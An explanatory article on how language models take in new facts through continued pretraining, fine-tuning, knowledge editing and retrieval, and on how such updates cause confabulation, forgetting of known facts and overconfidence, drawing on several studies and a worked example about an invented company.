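# Adding new facts to a trained language model without making it confabulate

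## What can go wrong when a finished model is given new facts?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its developers pretrain it by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting its numerical parameters, the weights, so that it predicts each next token a little better. In the process, the weights come to hold many facts, such as the capitals of countries or who runs which company. Those facts go no further than the training text. Operators who need to add facts later have four main methods: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, knowledge editing and retrieval.

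Each method can get a model to give the new answer, but it can also make the model's other answers less trustworthy. The best-known fault is confabulation, in which a model states a false or unsupported detail as fact. Many papers call this hallucination, but they also use that word for several other faults, which need different tests.

### How facts get into the weights

A language model stores a fact as a tendency, not as a sentence it can look up. For example, it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied how these tendencies form. The researchers resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted passages about fictional things, such as a fortieth government of Mars. In the repeated conditions, the model was trained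 on each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. The probability of the right completion jumped each time, then fell as training continued on other text. The gain was largest for the exact wording of the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for answers that required combining several sentences. These results suggest that a fact becomes firmly established if it appears often in the training text, but may fade almost entirely if it appears only once.

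Researchers partly understand where in the model this happens. A transformer, the standard design, alternates attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. According to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), a feed-forward layer does almost the same arithmetic as a lookup memory. It compares its input with a set of patterns (keys) and adds up the contents (values) attached to the patterns that match. An experiment in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) supports this for small, slightly modified transformers. Replacing the feed-forward part with one that held different facts made the model recall the new facts with over 99% accuracy. Where recall happens is less uniform in large models. In those based on Qwen, a family of open models, *Do All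 Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) traced more of the recall to early attention layers, which is a problem for any editing method that assumes facts are stored in the feed-forward layers.

A model is unlikely to lack room for a single new fact. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates, using random data, that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, which came from synthetic biographies. Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 2 gigabytes.

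### The cutoff, and the difference between weights and context

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a cutoff of January 2026, but the company released the model on June 9, 2026, so its knowledge was several months out of date at release.

Published cutoffs are only a rough guide to what a model knows. *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, can differ drastically from the reported one, partly because web crawls contain older copies of pages. *LLMLagBench* (2025) measured reliable knowledge up to September 2023 in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with a declared cutoff of July 2024. The cutoff in the model's own answers was September 2021. Its refusal rate rose from 5.9% to 32.2% on questions about events after the measured date, so it still attempted most of them.

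The context is the text that accompanies a question, and it consists of the operator's standing instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. It can change the model's answer without changing the weights, and its effect ends when the text is removed. For example, Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog a notice to Claude about a suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to the notice, the events came after the training cutoff and Claude "knows about them only from this notice". Without the notice, a model with the same weights would have no basis for answering questions about the suspension.

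What a model can infer from new facts can also depend on whether it receives them in context or through further training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes experiments that gave pretrained models the same new information in each way. Training sometimes produced surprisingly narrow learning, and in some tests the models could draw more inferences when the information was in context.

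### One new chief executive, four methods

Suppose Tarnwick Instruments, an invented company, replaces its chief executive Owen Pell with Ilse Marrant on September 1, 2026. A model whose training data ends in June still gives Pell as the chief executive, and its operator wants to correct this.

In **continued pretraining**, the operator gathers text that mentions the change, such as the press release and news reports, and resumes next-token training on it. The operator may also have another language model write synthetic documents that restate the appointment in many forms. The model was still trained on years of older text that named Pell, so it can end up associating both names with the position.

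A model given a new fact may contradict itself. It might complete a press release dated September 2026 with Marrant's name and still tell a customer that Pell is in charge. Something similar happens with real events. Vietnam merged most of its provinces in July 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had information about the reform, but 14 of those gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding only a date to the question recovered up to 100% of the new answers.

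**Supervised fine-tuning.** The operator writes prompts paired with the answers the model should give, for example "Who runs Tarnwick Instruments?" with "Ilse Marrant", and trains the model to produce those answers. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses, apart from a scaling constant,

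$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, accordingly class LoRA as a partial and modular change to the weights.

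*Losing a known fact.* Even a small correction can change unrelated answers, because it is applied every time the model answers. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, used LoRA at rank 8 to train Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on real changes from 2024 and 2025, including company appointments. Accuracy on the simplest questions about the new facts rose from 11.31% to 71.15%, but accuracy on questions about events before 2024 fell from 45.95% to 35.14%. Tarnwick's operator could teach the model about Marrant and find that it no longer correctly names the founder of some other company, which it had done the day before.

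In **knowledge editing**, a program calculates a change to selected weights, or adds a small memory, so that the model's answer switches from Pell to Marrant while unrelated answers stay the same. However, the edit may replace Pell with Marrant even in answers about the time before Marrant's appointment.

An edited model may give false answers about the past. For example, it may say that Ilse Marrant ran Tarnwick in 2025. Liu and his co-authors observed this kind of error with WISE, an editing method that keeps its changes in a side memory. They made a series of edits to record who was the world's richest person on five dates in 2024. The edited model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates, which was correct for two of them.

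**Retrieval** leaves the weights unchanged. When a question arrives, a search system looks for relevant documents and places them in the context. If the collection includes the announcement, the model can read Marrant's name there. The collection may well include last year's annual report too.

A model given new documents may repeat outdated information, or fail to answer even when the answer is in the text. When Phan and Nguyen supplied passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform together, small models with no prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that under several retrieval-based methods, Llama 3.1 8B abstained, or said it did not know, on 72.53% of questions even though the relevant facts were present. Abstaining is the right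 response when a fact is missing, but it is misleading when the context contains the answer.

### What papers mean by hallucination

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, define a hallucination as an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with the context. In one of their examples, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since held the Games. They call this answer outdated, not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They do count it as a hallucination when a model describes the collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

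Under the second definition, "Owen Pell" is not a hallucination, though it is still a problem for Tarnwick. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions of hallucination. It is safer to name the specific fault and test for it directly.

*Losing a known fact*, or factual forgetting, happens when a model answers a question correctly before an update but incorrectly afterward. To measure it, the tester needs to sample the model's answers before the update to find questions it reliably gets right, keep those questions out of the training data, and then measure how much accuracy on them falls. A single test after the update can miss the loss, because newly learned answers may offset the forgotten ones in the total score.

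To measure *inventing an answer to an unknown question*, a tester asks about things the model cannot know, or that do not exist, and counts how often it supplies specifics. For example, the tester could ask who heads Tarnwick's Lisbon office when Tarnwick has no such office. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on made-up concepts. Its six core models invented a meaning in 33.4% of cases when asked what such a concept meant. Their hallucination rates on the whole benchmark ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Models that abstained often on the made-up concepts also tended to abstain on real ones, so the test needs answerable questions too.

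To detect *contradictory answers*, a tester can ask several questions about the same fact, such as who runs Tarnwick, who ran it on a given date, and which company Ilse Marrant runs, and then count the sets of answers that cannot all be true. Results from the same benchmark hint at how common such contradictions may be. When asked only whether a made-up concept existed, the models wrongly said it did in 16.2% of cases, about half as often as they explained what it meant.

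*Overconfidence* means expressing or assigning more confidence than the rate of correct answers justifies. Measuring it requires both a confidence score and a correctness mark for each answer.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The wrong answer "Owen Pell" and the abstention "I don't know who runs Tarnwick now" both score zero, although only the wrong answer could mislead anyone. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave satisfactory descriptions for 38.80% of the items, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Llama abstained more often, which explains nearly all of the difference and would not show up in an accuracy score.

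The usual remedy is to grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced this scheme in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* with SimpleQA, a test of short questions that each have one indisputable answer, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps it. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o ranks higher on accuracy, but Claude ranks higher if each wrong answer subtracts a point, scoring −7.2 against GPT-4o's −22.6.

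The operator chooses the penalty for wrong answers according to how certain the model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-p$, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $p/(1+p)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score, which is one reason models guess.

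*AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer. Its index is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. A model that answers half the questions correctly and half incorrectly scores 0, and so does a model that abstains from every question. An operator checking an update should therefore look at the separate rates of correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions.

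### Measuring overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model to state a percentage with its answer, and also by asking the same question 100 times and taking the frequency of the most common answer. The stated percentages were consistently too high.

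Calibration error reduces the comparison to one number. The tester sorts the answers into $B$ groups by confidence and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ the share of that group that is correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ its average confidence.

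Say an updated model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The calibration error is

$$0.6 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14,$$

or 14 percentage points. Both groups are less accurate than their confidence implies, so this is overconfidence. The formula would give the same 14 points if both gaps ran the other way, and the tester has to check the direction separately.

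A low calibration error can also make a model look more useful than it is. If a model gave 64% confidence to every answer and was right 64% of the time, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell the correct name, Ilse Marrant, from a wrong one. Abstentions normally have no confidence figure and are left out of the calculation, so any report of calibration error should also give the abstention rate.

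## Does fine-tuning on new facts make a model wrong about old ones?

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up even if every training answer is correct. According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training on a question about it teaches the model to read the answer from the graph. But if the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to give the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without a basis for doing so.

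Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that the effect of training on a question depends on whether the model already contains the answer. If it does, training teaches the model to use that knowledge. If it does not, the model may memorise that one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful, or it may generalise and learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it contains one. Developers cannot rule out this generalisation, because they do not know exactly which facts a model contains. Goldberg concluded that they need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each.

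One reader objected in the comments that training all the weights could add the missing fact to the model, as pretraining does, so the model would no longer be guessing. Another asked for evidence, because OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an earlier model, showed fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

Goldberg wanted models to answer questions in general, so memorised training answers were of little use. Tarnwick's operator wants the model to memorise one answer, "Ilse Marrant", and so mainly needs to know whether memorising new facts is as harmless as Goldberg assumed.

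### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where was [a person] born?" The questions were closed-book, meaning the model had to answer from its weights.

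The researchers first had to find out which facts were new to the model. For each question, they wrote 10 prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. This gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories using a scheme they call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

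| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All 10 greedy answers correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | No greedy answer correct, but at least one sampled answer correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
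| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems to be reliable. Fine-tuned models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions, which were not in the training data. When the researchers used fewer than 10 prompts, they mislabeled more questions the model could answer as unknown, so an operator sorting facts this way should not rely on one or two prompts.

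The researchers used only real facts. They decided against invented answers about real subjects because these would often have replaced something the model already knew. Their results therefore apply more directly to adding facts than to replacing them, as in changing Owen Pell to Ilse Marrant.

Each training set had 6,142 questions on 12 kinds of fact, and the researchers varied the share that was unknown. They trained all the weights for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. They also noted the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set, usually between the fifth and the tenth. Stopping there is called early stopping. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

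### What happened as the model learned the new facts

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it correctly answered most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell.

The training sets were all the same size, so those with more unknown facts had fewer known ones to learn from, which could explain part of this effect. To check, the researchers removed the unknown examples and trained on the rest. At early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the models trained with unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy barely changed between early stopping and 50 epochs, so long training alone was not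 enough to cause the damage.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time, and on a mix with the natural proportions. The table gives the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Training questions | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
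| Highly known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

When the model was fine-tuned only on unknown examples, its accuracy on the highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The test had 2,464 of these questions, so the model lost about 980 answers that it had given reliably before. Fine-tuning on the natural mix did much less damage, although more than a third of its examples were unknown.

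The researchers summarised the relationship with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and $u$ is the same figure for unknown examples.

Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. Once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, $k = 0.5$ and $u = 0$, so the predicted accuracy is

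$$36.9 + 7.3 \times 0.5 = 40.55.$$

When it has learned the unknown half as well, $u = 0.5$ and the prediction is

$$40.55 - 8.3 \times 0.5 = 36.40.$$

The regression therefore predicts that learning 3,071 new facts lowers accuracy by 4.15 percentage points, or about 435 of the 10,481 test questions. In the experiment with a half-and-half set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The regression underestimates both figures by about 2.4 points but predicts the fall almost exactly.

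The regression explains 86% of the variation in accuracy, but many of its data points are not independent because they come from successive epochs of the same training runs. It describes this experiment well, but an operator should not use its coefficients to predict losses in another model. Kaplan and colleagues did reproduce the general pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with a loss of about 15 points in the smallest model and no loss when they trained only on known facts.

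Early stopping and removing unknown examples both protected the old facts, largely by preventing the model from learning the new ones. At the early stopping point the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and a filter for unknown facts would delete the Marrant example. These remedies suit an operator who is fine-tuning for another purpose, such as teaching a model to answer briefly, on data that happens to contain unfamiliar facts. Even then, Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when the data covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. Relabelling the unknown examples "I don't know" also reduced the damage, but it didn't teach the model the new facts either.

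### Why the best-known facts were not the best training data

Training only on facts that the model always gets right preserved the highly known answers best. Overall, though, that training set came third at early stopping, with 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for the maybe-known set.

Most of the difference came from maybe-known test questions. Accuracy on these was 60.1% after training on highly known facts and 69.9% after training on maybe-known ones, while accuracy on highly known questions was nearly the same under both kinds of training. This is probably because the model already ranks the right answer first for a highly known example, so it has little to learn beyond the answer format. For a maybe-known example, the model has the right answer but sometimes ranks another above it. Training can correct that order, and the model can then rank answers better for other facts it holds less firmly.

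Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found much the same in Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. They sorted facts into five groups by how often the model completed them correctly, and trained on each group for one epoch. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B scored 57.53% after training on facts it had completed correctly in 25–50% of attempts, 53.93% after training on the best-known group, and 45.47% after training on facts it had never got right. The order was the same for the 70B model.

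Their results also show that a short run can do damage. All the groups did best with only 240 examples. When the 8B model was trained on facts it had never got right, going from 240 examples to 1,920 lowered its accuracy by 8.86 points, even though it saw each example only once. Early stopping worked for PaLM 2-S because the researchers chose the epoch by measuring accuracy. Training for a small number of epochs without measuring accuracy does not give the same protection.

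### Confident errors and sudden forgetting

Sampling gives only an estimate of what a model knows. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) avoided relying on such estimates by training a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the model on sentences about these people that it had not seen, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

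The model learned in three stages. It quickly picked up which answers were common for each attribute, then made no visible progress for a while, and finally began to learn about individual people. Just as it began to get those people right, it also began to confidently favour particular wrong answers about 16,000 people who were not in the training data.

They detected this with the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the correct answer. The data contained 200 universities. A model that knows nothing about a person should give each university a probability of 1/200, for an average loss of $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. Suppose it instead gives 90% to one university chosen blindly and divides the remaining 10% among the other 199. It will be right once in 200 cases, and its average loss will be

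$$\tfrac{1}{200}(-\ln 0.9) + \tfrac{199}{200}\left(-\ln \tfrac{0.1}{199}\right) \approx 7.6.$$

A loss above the no-knowledge level therefore indicates overconfidence, and Zucchet and colleagues found such a loss for the unseen people. The model was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so lower confidence gave some indication that an answer might be wrong.

At this point the model had not been fine-tuned or seen any question paired with an answer. So training on unknown answers cannot be the only source of confabulation, although it may make the problem worse.

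The researchers next fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Its performance on questions about the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. The model still answered some questions about the original people correctly, and with longer training it learned the new facts.

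Mixing biographies of the original people into the update, a technique called replay, reduced the final loss of knowledge and helped the model recover, but did not prevent the initial drop. By contrast, the researchers saw no collapse when they fine-tuned a model on people from its earlier training data whose details it recalled poorly. Its accuracy on a group of 120,000 such people rose from around 50% to nearly 70%. This agrees with the PaLM 2-S results, in which partly known facts were also the most useful to train on.

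PaLM 2-S lost old facts mainly while it was learning the new ones, whereas the small model lost them before it learned the new ones. The experiments also differ in model size, data format and how much known material accompanied the new facts, and any of these could affect when the loss occurs.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, about 2,000 invented people with four attributes each. They then fine-tuned it on questions, some about people it had never seen. When all the questions about one attribute, such as university, were about unseen people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for people it knew fell by more than half.

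The researchers then replaced only some of the questions about an attribute. Accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated if they kept the remaining questions about known people, but it fell sharply even with few unknown facts if they removed those questions. A small update can therefore do serious harm if it contains no known facts of the same kind. This may also be why the regression for PaLM 2-S underestimates the fall in accuracy for a training set made up entirely of unknown facts. It predicts a fall of 8.3 points, but the measured fall between the two stopping points was 11.7.

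This suggests that Tarnwick's operator could add questions about chief executives whom the model already names correctly. The replay experiments suggest that this would reduce the damage but might not prevent it.

### Has the model learned to make things up?

These experiments show that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model wrong about old ones. Schulman and Goldberg predicted that the model would learn a general habit of answering questions even when it lacks the knowledge to do so. A drop in accuracy on old facts is weak evidence for this broader prediction.

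Like Kaplan and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model gets a question wrong that it answered correctly before fine-tuning. They note that the model may have forgotten the fact, or may still store it but give a different answer, and they do not try to separate the two. Either could happen without making the model more likely to invent answers to questions it never could answer.

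Their test could hardly have detected a stronger habit of guessing. Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S already placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. Such answers score zero before and after training, so more guessing would not lower accuracy on these questions. Detecting it would require testing for invented answers before and after the update.

The researchers offer one argument that the model learns a general habit of guessing. They tested it on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, and its performance fell on these too. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The drop was smaller, at up to 6 points compared with up to 14 for the kinds it had trained on. A habit of guessing would explain this, but so would damage to weights that the model uses for many kinds of fact.

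Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters in one training set and were always B or C in another. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's guesses approached an even spread over all four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

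This supports part of the conjecture, because the model learned a default response to unfamiliar questions from its unfamiliar training examples. But the conjecture cannot easily explain why PaLM 2-S forgot highly known facts, because a model that guesses only when a question is unfamiliar should still name Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind.

Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning, Goldberg's remedy, works only with the right scoring. They gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but learned to abstain when abstaining lost none. If abstaining loses no points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

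Other results suggest that some of the "forgotten" facts are still in the model. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on unknown facts and then, at the end of training, on a smaller number of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the test questions came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in random order worked less well. Accuracy also recovered for attributes that the late examples did not cover, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost those facts altogether. But the main runs lasted only three epochs, probably too few for the model to learn most of the new facts, so the method may not work as well for an operator who needs the model to learn them.

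Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90% of the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights without reducing accuracy, and in some cases accuracy rose by more than 10 points. This shows that much of the change was unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because resetting a weight to its old value may restore knowledge that fine-tuning had removed.

The studies disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. Dang and colleagues found that training on new facts weakened their model's attention to the name of the person in the question, and that limiting changes in attention reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed while old knowledge collapsed. They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that the new facts had corrupted the stored ones.

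## Why are old facts lost, and can the loss be prevented?

The right remedy depends on what causes the loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations: copied behaviour, limited capacity, and interference between similar facts.

Schulman's explanation is copied behaviour, in which the model learns a general habit of answering. If this is the main cause, unknown facts should do about the same damage regardless of topic.

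If limited capacity causes the loss, the weights lack room for the old and new facts together. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and calculates that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less generous estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. A small model might therefore be full after pretraining.

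Interference means that learning about one thing disturbs what the model stores about similar things. A new fact about a place with a familiar-sounding name should therefore damage facts about real places, while a fact about something unlike anything in the pretraining data should do little harm.

### Familiar names and random identifiers

To test these predictions, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on between 1,000 and 1 million made-up facts, each pairing an invented place with a real country chosen at random. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name.

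The model learned all the invented facts in every run. After it learned a million name-like places, its accuracy on real places it had known well was 39 percentage points below its peak. When random identifiers replaced the name-like places, the loss was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference to the loss, which was 38–41 points for name-like places and 4 points for identifiers. The harm therefore depended on the name of the place and hardly at all on the answer.

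This is strong evidence that old facts aren't lost simply because the model runs out of capacity. An identifier with eight random hexadecimal digits contains 32 bits of information, and the choice of country adds about 8. A million such facts total about 40 million bits, or just over 1% of what a model this size could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Random identifiers should also need at least as much capacity as name-like places, yet the model stored a million of them with little loss.

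The evidence against copied behaviour is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues argue that a habit of answering should develop equally from both kinds of example. But the identifiers are easy to recognise, so the model could learn to guess the country of anything beginning with "Loc_" without changing how it answers questions about Milan.

The researchers also created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random pieces. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each kind of name and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

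| Kind of name | Average similarity to real cities | Loss on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rose steadily with the similarity, as expected if interference is the cause. But a learned habit could also spread more easily between similar names, so this result is not conclusive. Kaplan and colleagues therefore checked whether the vectors for real places moved during training. In the first epoch, the vectors changed direction by about 5% (one minus the cosine similarity) with both kinds of name, probably because the model was learning the question format. The change then stayed near 5% with random identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. A habit of answering does not obviously explain this extra movement.

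### How one new fact can change another answer

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified memory. It represents each subject, such as Milan, by a vector called a key, and each possible answer, such as Italy, by another vector. It stores a fact by multiplying the answer vector by the key and adding the result to a matrix:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^{\top}.$$

Here $k_x$ is the key of subject $x$, $f(x)$ is the answer stored for it, and $u_y$ is the vector for answer $y$. To answer a question about $x$, the memory calculates a score for every possible answer,

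$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x,$$

and chooses the answer with the highest score.

Suppose that fine-tuning adds a new subject $n$ with the answer $a$. The training loss is $-\ln p_a(n)$, where $p_y(n)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to answer $y$. The slope of this loss with respect to a score is $p_y(n)-1$ for the correct answer and $p_y(n)$ for every other answer. Since each score depends on the matrix through $u_y^{\top}Wk_n$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

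$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a-\bar u)\,k_n^{\top}, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y(n)\,u_y.$$

The step raises the score of the correct answer and lowers the scores of the answers that the model had favoured. But the same matrix also produces the scores for every old subject. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

$$u_y^{\top}\Delta W k_h = \eta\;u_y^{\top}(u_a-\bar u)\;\times\;k_n^{\top}k_h.$$

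The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. If both keys have length 1, the overlap equals their cosine similarity. If the overlap is zero, adding the new fact doesn't change the old answer.

For a two-dimensional example, let Italy be $(1,0)$, Greece be $(0,1)$ and Milan's key be $(1,0)$. If the memory contains only the fact that Milan is in Italy, then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

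and Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

Now teach the memory that Bergadena is in Greece. Let Bergadena's key be $(0.8, 0.6)$, which has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's. Before the update, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece. The standard conversion (raise $e$ to the power of each score and divide by the total) turns these scores into probabilities of 69% and 31%. This gives

$$u_a-\bar u = (0,1)-(0.69,0.31) = (-0.69,0.69).$$

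With a learning rate of 1, Bergadena's score falls by 0.69 for Italy and rises by 0.69 for Greece. Milan's scores change by 0.8 times as much, or 0.55. Milan now scores 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the memory returns Greece for Milan. The table compares this with an update for a random identifier whose key is $(0.28, 0.96)$.

| New subject | Overlap with Milan | New subject's scores after the update (Italy, Greece) | Milan's scores after the update (Italy, Greece) |
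|---|---|---|---|
| Bergadena | 0.80 | 0.11, 0.69 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee | 0.28 | −0.29, 0.57 | 0.84, 0.16 |

The memory learns both new facts, but only Bergadena displaces the old one. (The learning rate in this example is unrealistically large, so that a single step is enough.)

In a real update, the effects of many new facts partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the disturbance left over is roughly proportional to

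$$\eta\sqrt{S/d},$$

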